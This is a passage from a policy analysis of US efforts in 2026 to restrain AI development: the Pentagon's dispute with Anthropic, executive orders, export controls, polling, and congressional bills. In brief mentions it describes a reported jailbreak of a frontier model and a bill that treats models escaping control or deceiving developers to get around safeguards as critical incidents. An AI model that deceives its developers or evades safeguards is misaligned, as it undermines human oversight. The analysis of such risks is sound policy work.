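Governments have also changed their vocabulary. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, not on bias or free speech. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from safety, which includes giving AI human values, to security, which includes protecting AI from attack.

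The British institute's new name is weak evidence that restraint has weakened. The institute had no power to block a model before the change, so Britain lost no binding brake. It also kept testing models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the institute was among those that tried to defeat the safeguards on the company's Fable 5 model in the weeks before its launch. The change matters more for harms that involve no attacker, such as discrimination, because a security agency has little reason to study them.

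### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest case of security officials removing a limit is a contract dispute with Anthropic. The company had loosened its terms for military customers but still barred them from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense), ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a court's account, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the new language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

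The administration then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger national security. Trump and Hegseth ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using the company's products. They also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military work, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On March 6 the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

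Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed:

| Date in 2026 | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Ruled for Anthropic at an early stage | |
| April 8 | | Refused to suspend the designation |
| August 27 | Set the designation aside | |
| September 25 | | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin in California called the government's record "slim" and found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to use Claude was a security risk. The majority thought balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

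The Pentagon's supporters have a serious argument, because a commander who depends on a system needs to know that it will work. The government argued that Anthropic might cut off access because of its "ideological" views (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but objects to a supplier that takes the work and keeps control over lawful military uses. These concerns are a reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to defence.

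On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company warned that the Pentagon could punish any company that refuses its demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

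Anthropic's contract terms were not a policy brake, since a company wrote them, and they restricted how the military used AI rather than how capable it could become. The case is still relevant because the government put no limits of its own in their place. In May, government lawyers defended the designation in court while other officials looked for a way to adopt Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, for cyber defence. Officials evidently thought the technology was safe enough to use but objected to a company deciding when they could use it.

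Trump extended this position to every supplier in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells military and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or substantially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also tells them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year. Agencies must obtain the most advanced models "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting fast adoption first.

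NSPM-11 requires systems to be reliable and controllable, and it prioritizes research on both. But it moves control from the developer to the state. If a military AI began to misbehave, its developer would need the government's permission to shut it down, even though the developer would probably understand the fault best.

### Early access for the government

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed an order that could delay a model's release. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order states that it does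 not authorize mandatory licensing.

Fear of China had already weakened the order. Trump withdrew an earlier version on May 21, reportedly because he thought it would hold back American companies competing with Chinese models, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). That version would have asked for up to 90 days of early access. The White House proposed early access because of concern about hacking, then cut the period by two thirds because of concern about the race with China. Both were security arguments, and the administration weighed them within a few weeks.

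The test's narrow subject also limits what the order can restrain. A model that was very good at AI research but ordinary at hacking would not be covered, even though that kind of model would drive recursive self-improvement.

CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration had briefly considered licensing but still had little desire to regulate AI. This was a fair reading of the order's text, but it became much less convincing on June 12, when the government forced a company to withdraw two models.

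### The export-control order

That afternoon, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for every customer that night and restored them on July 1. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

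The government gave no detailed reasons. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), the order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and the White House worried that China could gain access to the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It thought the same standard, if applied to everyone, would halt nearly all new frontier model releases. Anthropic had an interest in minimizing the problem, but outsiders can't check the government's side because it published no evidence.

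This fully qualified as a threat under securitization theory because officials had an adversary in mind, acted urgently, and used an exceptional measure. The Hugging Face attacks had no foreign enemy behind them, which may be another reason they led only to a voluntary accord.

The order probably cut off more users than it needed to. It applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying. A company that could reliably check its users' nationality might have kept serving Americans. Companies now have a reason to build such checks, and if they do, the next order like this could have a much smaller effect.

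### Licensing without a licensing law

OpenAI soon faced a similar restriction without a formal order. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that the administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

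Adam Conner, who wrote that article for the left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did. Officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. A company can refuse in theory, but after June 12 it knows what might follow if it does. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion, calling the system "de facto involuntary".

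The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in Lawfare, lists basic facts that were still unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether companies can still share those models with other governments. A developer therefore can't be sure in advance what would get its model approved, and outsiders can't tell whether the rules are becoming stricter.

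Secrecy also makes favouritism easier. Conner imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. They could also delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. Such favouritism is easier to suspect because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court when it restricted the company's models.

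Even critics who do not suspect bad motives see a lack of preparation. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals "almost vibes-based" in comments quoted by PYMNTS. He thought officials had dismissed the risks for so long that they had not hired the experts they needed. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) objects that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. If officials come to agree, they could end the restrictions for the same reason the early-access period was shortened.

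The legal basis for wider restrictions is uncertain. The legal publication Just Security argues that a president can't create mandatory licensing without authority from Congress and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The export-control order avoided this problem by relying on existing powers. The D.C. Circuit's deference to Hegseth might encourage officials to use such powers more boldly, although that case concerned Pentagon purchases rather than limits on what a company may release.

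Anthropic and Conner both want Congress to replace these improvised powers with a process set out in law. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models if the process is transparent and based on technical facts. Conner would make the power temporary and require disclosure and court review. Such limits would make the brake harder to abuse, and companies might then resist it less. But the limits could also take away its speed, which is its main advantage.

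### What security powers leave untouched

Security officials can stop a release within hours, but none of their actions in 2026 was designed to slow the development of more capable AI:

| Measure | What it restricted | Force | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's designation | The company's business with the government and its contractors | Binding, but disputed in court | May have reduced Anthropic's revenue |
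| Executive Order 14409 | The timing of a release, by up to 30 days | Voluntary | No limit on training or internal use |
| NSPM-11 | Suppliers' control over military AI | Binding on agencies | Encourages faster development and adoption |
| Export-control order | Foreigners' access to two models, for 19 days | Binding | Anthropic's foreign staff lost access |
| Request to OpenAI | General access to GPT-5.6, for 12 days | Informal | None intended |

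Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, a company could release a new model at once but could not use it to build better ones. Almost the opposite happened in June 2026, when the public lost access to the newest models for less than three weeks but the companies could keep using them for research. The one exception was the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees. AI labs hire researchers from all over the world, so a long ban like that could slow a lab considerably, but officials wrote it to keep secrets from other countries.

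Security officials have little reason to want a general slowdown. They want to keep dangerous models from hostile governments and criminals, and to give their own agencies the best ones. Holding back a release can serve both aims, because the government gets the model before everyone else. A limit on training would also deny the government future models.

Some security measures could still help with a later slowdown. NSPM-11 tells agencies to help companies protect their technology from theft. If that preserved more of the American lead, the country could pause for longer without falling behind, as Aschenbrenner argued. The NSA's tests could also give the government the skilled inspectors it would need to enforce any limit on development.

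The hazard rate may therefore rise for some brakes and fall for others. As models become more useful to attackers, officials will probably hold back more releases, but they may become less willing to limit training because each new model is also worth more to the military. Someone who counts every delayed release as a sign of growing restraint could expect a slowdown that those officials do not want.

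### A pause in the name of national security

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, has tried to use the security argument for a brake on development itself. In an interview published on December 7 (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*), she called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models and building new data centres, and for an end to sales of powerful chips to China. McNamara (2026), in *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects*, adds that the plan includes an AI bill of rights.

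The chip ban partly answers the usual objection to a pause, because with fewer American chips, Chinese companies would probably need longer to catch up. But like the export controls Amodei wants, it could make China less willing to join a mutual pause.

Slotkin also proposes a committee of members from both parties and both houses of Congress, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. Such a committee could develop expertise that most members lack and examine classified evidence, including the NSA's tests. But it might not ensure restraint, because legislators who oversee a powerful technology for the sake of national security may come to want more of it. McMahon chaired the atomic committee when he urged Truman to build the hydrogen bomb.

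National security is only one of Slotkin's reasons. In a statement the same day, *Now is the moment for action*, Slotkin (2026) also named the future of the economy and of work. A senator's proposal is evidence of demand for a pause, not of its adoption. But it does show that politicians can use the security argument to support a pause, while Bessent and Johnson use it to oppose one.

### Whether the framing changes minds

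Securitization needs a willing audience, and counting words in official texts can't show whether anyone was persuaded. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested this in a June 2018 survey experiment with 2,000 American adults, reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They told everyone that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short articles, which urged the United States to stay ahead, warned of the dangers of an arms race, or appealed to humanity's common interest. A control group read none.

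Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. The articles had little effect, except that the warning about an arms race reduced support for military investment by about a quarter. Neither the appeal to stay ahead nor the appeal to common humanity noticeably changed that support.

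Many people also supported both policies. Answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so someone who wanted more military AI was about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation. A president could probably find public support for either course.

The experiment took place more than four years before ChatGPT, and a few sentences from a researcher are much weaker than months of presidential speeches. Its questions also covered military spending and cooperation, not pausing development. But it gives some reason to doubt that talk of a race automatically turns voters against restraint. Officials may be a more important audience than voters, since the export-control order of June 12 needed no public approval.

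## Whether public demand becomes policy

Security officials can hold back a model without asking the public, but a law that slows AI development has to pass a legislature whose members want to be re-elected. People who think brakes will become more likely expect voters to push for such a law. Most Americans already say AI is moving too fast, so the open questions are what they want done about it, how much they care, and whether legislators will respond.

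### What Americans want

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from NORC's randomly recruited panel. Sixty-four percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, which was Trump's and Johnson's main reason for not slowing down.

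A Fox News poll asked voters to choose between a careful approach to AI and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten chose rapid progress (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The poll came out six days after Amodei called for a slowdown.

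Support for a halt also depends heavily on what else is on offer. For AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a group that favours AI safety rules surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels in June and made them choose between pairs of policies:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% |
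| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

The ban would have covered all systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. A campaigner could truthfully report that 63 percent of voters chose it, and an opponent that 21 percent did. Most voters want mandatory standards, which a legislature could pass without slowing AI.

Most polls on superintelligence come from organizations with a stake in the subject. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building it, surveyed 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025. The institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe. The Sentience Institute, a think tank interested in the moral status of AI, had earlier found 63 percent support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI (*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*,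 2024). In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82 percent agreed that companies shouldn't build such AI until they can show that they control it, but that figure is probably too high because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them.

In a late September 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The poll did not offer the condition "until it is safe".

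These majorities are real, but many people haven't settled on a policy. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. These shares add up to well over 100 percent, so at least a third of the sample supported both.

Only a minority of Americans share MIRI's reasons for wanting a ban. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans about Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, 22 percent agreed and 50 percent disagreed.

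### Whether concern has grown with capability

If stronger AI creates demand for restraint, concern should have climbed steeply since 2023. But polls on the pace of AI are hard to compare because only some let people answer "not sure". In May 2026, for example, the share of Americans who told YouGov that AI was moving too fast appeared to fall from 71 to 65 percent in three weeks. However, the three answers in the earlier poll (YouGov, 2026) add up to 100 percent, while those in the later poll leave 12 percent with no opinion.

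The last column of the table leaves out people without an opinion. The 2023 figures come from *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* and the February 2026 figures from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 60% |
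| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| YouGov, early May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| YouGov, late May 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

Concern was only 5 to 15 points higher in 2026 than in 2023. The latest 2026 figure, from after the Hugging Face incident and Amodei's call to slow down, is also the lowest for that year. Differences in wording and sampling could explain the low figure, but the table shows no surge in concern after those events.

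A question that one pollster repeats is better evidence. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists six rounds of a question about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 (when the wording was slightly different) and 38 percent in December 2022. It jumped to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. It then stayed almost level even though AI improved enormously, at 51, 50 and, in June 2026, 52 percent.

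Views of AI's effects have been less stable. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent between April 2025 and March 2026. Over the same period, the share who said the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose only from 69 to 74 percent, perhaps because it was already high.

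In some countries opinion moved the other way. In many of the 30 countries covered by a survey cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), more people said in 2025 than in 2022 that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. So more capable AI doesn't automatically make people more worried, although the survey ended before the acceleration of 2026.

One reason may be that many people haven't noticed what AI can do. In YouGov's late May poll, 43 percent of Americans said AI was worse than people at thinking and reasoning, and only 17 percent said it was better. If opinion follows what people see at work or in the news, it could stay level for years and then change quickly, as it did in 2023.

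### How much voters care

Political scientists distinguish support for a policy from salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. AI regulation has plenty of support, but AI has very little salience. When Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults in July to name the country's most important problem, fewer than one in 200 mentioned advancing computers or technology. That share did not exceed 1 percent in any month from January to July.

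A September poll found much the same, although its sponsor would have liked a different answer. The sponsor was a new organization launched by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had opposed in a failed run for Congress. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of the 1,502 registered voters polled said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that voters' top priorities just before the November elections were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war.

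People sound much more insistent when asked about AI by itself. In a Fox News poll in May, 40 percent of voters called it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and another 37 percent called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The two results are compatible, since a voter can think AI regulation is urgent and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices.

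AI is most likely to become a voting issue through fear of job losses, which is growing. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of adults who said AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. Pew, which asked about the next 20 years, found a rise from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. People worry less about their own jobs, but that fear is growing too. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27 percent.

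By the summer of 2026, this fear had not changed what voters called the country's main problem. In each month from January to July, between 1 and 3 percent named unemployment or jobs, with no upward trend. If AI layoffs had begun to drive political demand, that share should have been rising.

None of these polls measured whether fear for jobs or fear of losing control of AI would change more votes. The AP-NORC respondents rated the two about equally. Job losses seem likelier to move people, because workers who have been replaced can see what happened without understanding AI. But demands to protect jobs lead less directly to a brake. Almost three quarters of Americans in a March 2026 Ipsos poll wanted the government to act to prevent job losses from AI, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026). The government could do this without slowing AI, as Amodei's proposed remedies show.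 Fear of losing control is a reason to slow the most capable models specifically, but it concerns something few voters have experienced.

### Opposition to data centres

Public opposition to AI has influenced policy most on data centres. In YouGov's late May poll, 60 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data centre in their community and 24 percent said they would support one. Data centres burden people who live nearby, who can attend council meetings in large numbers, and local governments already have the power to refuse permits. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, responded to protests against a proposed data centre with a one-year moratorium on new ones. State legislators have since proposed the record number of restrictions described earlier.

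Residents who oppose local data centres mostly complain about farmland, water and electricity bills, but some also seem to be objecting to unregulated AI. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no rules for AI, 57 percent chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative was data centres with AI safety rules and protections for workers, even though that alternative included nothing about water or electricity.

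A local refusal often doesn't stop a data centre from being built. The month that St. Charles acted, Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data centre complex. The developer went ahead on the same land, outside the city limits. A company that abandons a site can also look for another in a different county, state or country. By early 2025, Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, had counted $18 billion worth of American projects that opponents had blocked and $46 billion worth that they had delayed.

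The effect on frontier AI would be small even if none of the blocked capacity moved elsewhere. If local opposition cut AI companies' compute by 10 percent, they would reach any given amount about four weeks late in Gan's scenario, where compute doubles every six months. Research capacity in that model grows with the square root of compute, so it would fall by about 5 percent. Opponents would have to block three quarters of the compute to set it back by a full year.

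Companies could reduce even that loss by keeping their remaining chips for research and serving fewer customers. And if METR is right about Anthropic, more training compute isn't what has sped up AI recently. A national moratorium on new data centres, like the one in Slotkin's plan, would be harder to avoid because companies would have to build abroad. But building abroad could put more chips beyond the reach of American inspectors and make a later limit on training harder to enforce.

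The fights over data centres may affect politics more than computing. They create local groups with members, meetings and experience of winning, and Birkland found that it takes organized groups to turn a sudden disaster into policy. But these groups might not stay interested in AI. A governor who makes developers pay for their own electricity, as Pennsylvania's is trying to do, could satisfy many residents without restricting any AI models.

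### From opinion to law

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983) compared changes in American public opinion with changes in policy from 1935 to 1979. The two usually moved in the same direction, especially when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Concern about AI rose sharply in 2023 and stayed high, but AI has never been a salient issue.

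Majority support for a policy is far from a guarantee that it will be adopted. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public support in each state for 39 policies, from abortion rules to education. State policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, though it matched more often on issues that got more attention.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page were more pessimistic in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), a study of 1,779 proposed changes in national policy. They found that average citizens' views had almost no independent effect once they accounted for what wealthy people and interest groups wanted. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90 percent of these proposals, and that middle-income Americans got their way nearly half the time when the two groups disagreed. Neither side's figures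 suggest that Congress will slow AI simply because 64 percent of adults think it is moving too fast.

A legislator can gain votes by ignoring a large majority if the minority cares more about the issue. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a district and divide as in the AP-NORC poll, with 192,000 thinking AI is moving too fast and 24,000 too slowly. If the issue decides the vote of 1 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, siding with the majority wins 1,920 votes and loses 2,400. The 1 and 10 percent are invented, but people whose jobs or investments depend on AI probably care more than the average worried voter.

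Gun control is a well-known American example of broad public support failing to become law. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children at a school in Connecticut, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. A bill to extend the checks got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Opponents of gun control were fewer but much more likely to base their vote on the issue. Broad support can eventually help, since Congress did pass a narrower gun law nine years later, in 2022, after another school massacre.

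Voters who want slower AI also have little idea which party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, and the rest were split almost evenly. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) cites a Fox News poll in which 63 percent lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI properly. Politicians can use that distrust to argue against almost any AI bill.

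Low salience does leave a lot of room for demand to grow. Demand for a brake, the *D* in the formula for the hazard rate, depends on how many people want one and how many of them would vote because of it. Since 64 percent already say AI is moving too fast, the number who want a brake can grow by a factor of 1.6 at most, while the number who would vote because of it could grow tenfold or more. Forecasters looking for early signs of a binding brake should therefore watch lists of voters' top issues more closely than polls on whether AI is moving too fast.

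Public concern about an issue can rise within weeks and fade before a legislature acts. In Gallup's monthly surveys, the share of Americans who named immigration as the most important problem rose from 10 percent in January 2026 to 20 percent in February, then fell to 8 percent by May. If concern about AI rose and fell as quickly, Congress would have about three months to act on it. Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

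## Parties and unusual coalitions

An issue that would otherwise fade from the news within months can last much longer if a political party adopts it. In the autumn of 2026, neither American party had fully adopted AI restraint. Both had members who supported it, and President Trump and Speaker Johnson opposed it most firmly.

### What polarization does to a brake

When a party makes a policy part of its identity, its candidates campaign on it and its staff keep drafting bills even when voters are focused on other issues. But the other party then has a reason to block the policy, even if many of its members would otherwise support it, because passing it would give its opponents a victory.

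Climate policy shows both effects. In 2008 the two presidential nominees, Barack Obama and John McCain, supported a cap on greenhouse gas emissions with tradable permits. After Obama won, the House passed such a cap with eight Republican votes, but the Senate never voted on it. Democrats stayed committed and passed a large climate law in 2022 with no Republican votes. In 2025 a Republican Congress repealed much of it.

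Democrats could pass the 2022 law alone because it consisted mainly of taxes and spending, which the Senate can approve by a simple majority. Most other bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Licences, mandatory tests and limits on training are regulations, so they would almost certainly need 60 votes. A party that antagonized the other by making AI restraint its own cause would therefore still need the other party's votes.

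Presidents can speed up this division. Frances Lee's *Dividers, Not Uniters* (2008), a study of the Senate from 1981 to 2004, found that senators split more along party lines on issues that were on the president's agenda. Trump talked about AI constantly in the autumn of 2026, so Republicans who wanted restraint risked appearing disloyal.

### Republicans

On September 13 Trump said "we can put guardrails" on AI. The next day he called the danger a "hoax", and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes a post saying the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Reuters reported that in early November he said he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we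 oppose any form of robust regulation".

Trump's tone changed more than his position. In September he also wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and in June his administration had used some of that power to make Anthropic withdraw two models. He has accepted limits that he controls but resisted limits that Congress would write. His milder language in November is therefore stronger evidence that he might issue another executive order than that he would sign a bill.

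His allies gave different reasons for keeping Congress out. David Sacks and several Silicon Valley investors suspected regulatory capture. Johnson called fears that AI would wipe out humanity overstated and wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the labs to agree on a common approach. The voluntary White House Accord, signed two weeks later, largely matched what Johnson had asked for.

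Other Republicans disagreed openly. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was investigating AI's "existential risk". Senator Thom Tillis, who was about to retire, rejected the word "hoax", but he wanted the industry to write the first rules and Congress to later put some of them into law. Senator John Kennedy planned a bill requiring a "kill switch", according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

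Mike Rogers, the Senate nominee in Michigan, said Amodei had convinced him of the need to slow down. Rogers is a Trump ally running in a swing state, and he probably would not have contradicted the president if he had expected to lose Republican votes over it. But he was one candidate, and few of his colleagues treated the subject as pressing. Several senators told Roll Call that they did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their party's policy lunch on September 15, the day after the "hoax" posts.

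### Democrats

Democrats mostly agreed that Congress should act quickly but disagreed about what it should do. House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries called House Democrats together to discuss the options, and Obama privately urged the party to make AI a top priority. Basu describes Democrats as distrustful of the AI companies, frightened by their warnings and divided over whether to shut down AI development.

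Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas made the strictest proposal, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violators. In December Senator Slotkin also called for a pause. Representative Ro Khanna of California preferred to certify new models, make companies liable for harm and create a new federal agency, Gold reports.

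Senator Mark Warner of Virginia was more cautious. His bill would set up tests of frontier models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wanted a bipartisan committee that could compel testimony.

Senator Adam Schiff of California gives one reason Democrats might stay interested. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) argues that Congress failed when it let social media companies regulate themselves, and that it must not repeat the mistake with AI. This is a case for regulating AI companies in general, so a Democrat could accept it and still vote against a pause.

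### What each bill could stop

In September the bill with the best prospects was a Senate draft by two Republicans, Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. It would have placed a duty of care on AI developers, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof of these precautions and sent government auditors to test the products, as reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). The negotiators also discussed letting the government block an unsafe model and letting the company challenge that decision in court.

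Cruz described the bill as covering catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Under that description, the bill might not have covered an AI that escaped human control, though Klobuchar spoke more broadly of "the greatest risks". By late September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

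Hawley's bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would bar companies from deploying a covered model, or releasing it as open source, unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Breaking the rule would cost at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Hawley presented the programme as a more orderly version of tests the administration was already running informally. That framing might make the bill easier for Republicans to support.

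The House produced the most detailed proposals. The FRONTIER Act was introduced in July with three sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, explains that the bill would have let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model, including its use inside the company that made it. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident included loss of control and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). Three House Republicans had therefore sponsored a bill that treated as serious the danger Trump later called a hoax.

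The bills differ most in what they would let the government stop:

| Proposal | What it could stop | Who would decide | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Release of an unsafe model | Federal government, with a role for courts | Both parties |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Deployment of a model outside the testing programme | Energy Department | Both parties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A model already running, in an emergency | Department of Homeland Security | Both parties |
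| FRONTIER Act, July version | Release or internal use, by emergency order | Commerce Department | Both parties |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | A dangerous model, but with no binding federal safety standards | Commerce Department, using independent testers | Democrats |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model without approval | Commerce Department, using independent testers | Democrats |
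| SAFE AI Act draft | Release, internal use and fast growth in capabilities | Commerce Department, with evaluators inside companies | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, and advanced development during a pause | New Cabinet department | An independent and a Democrat |

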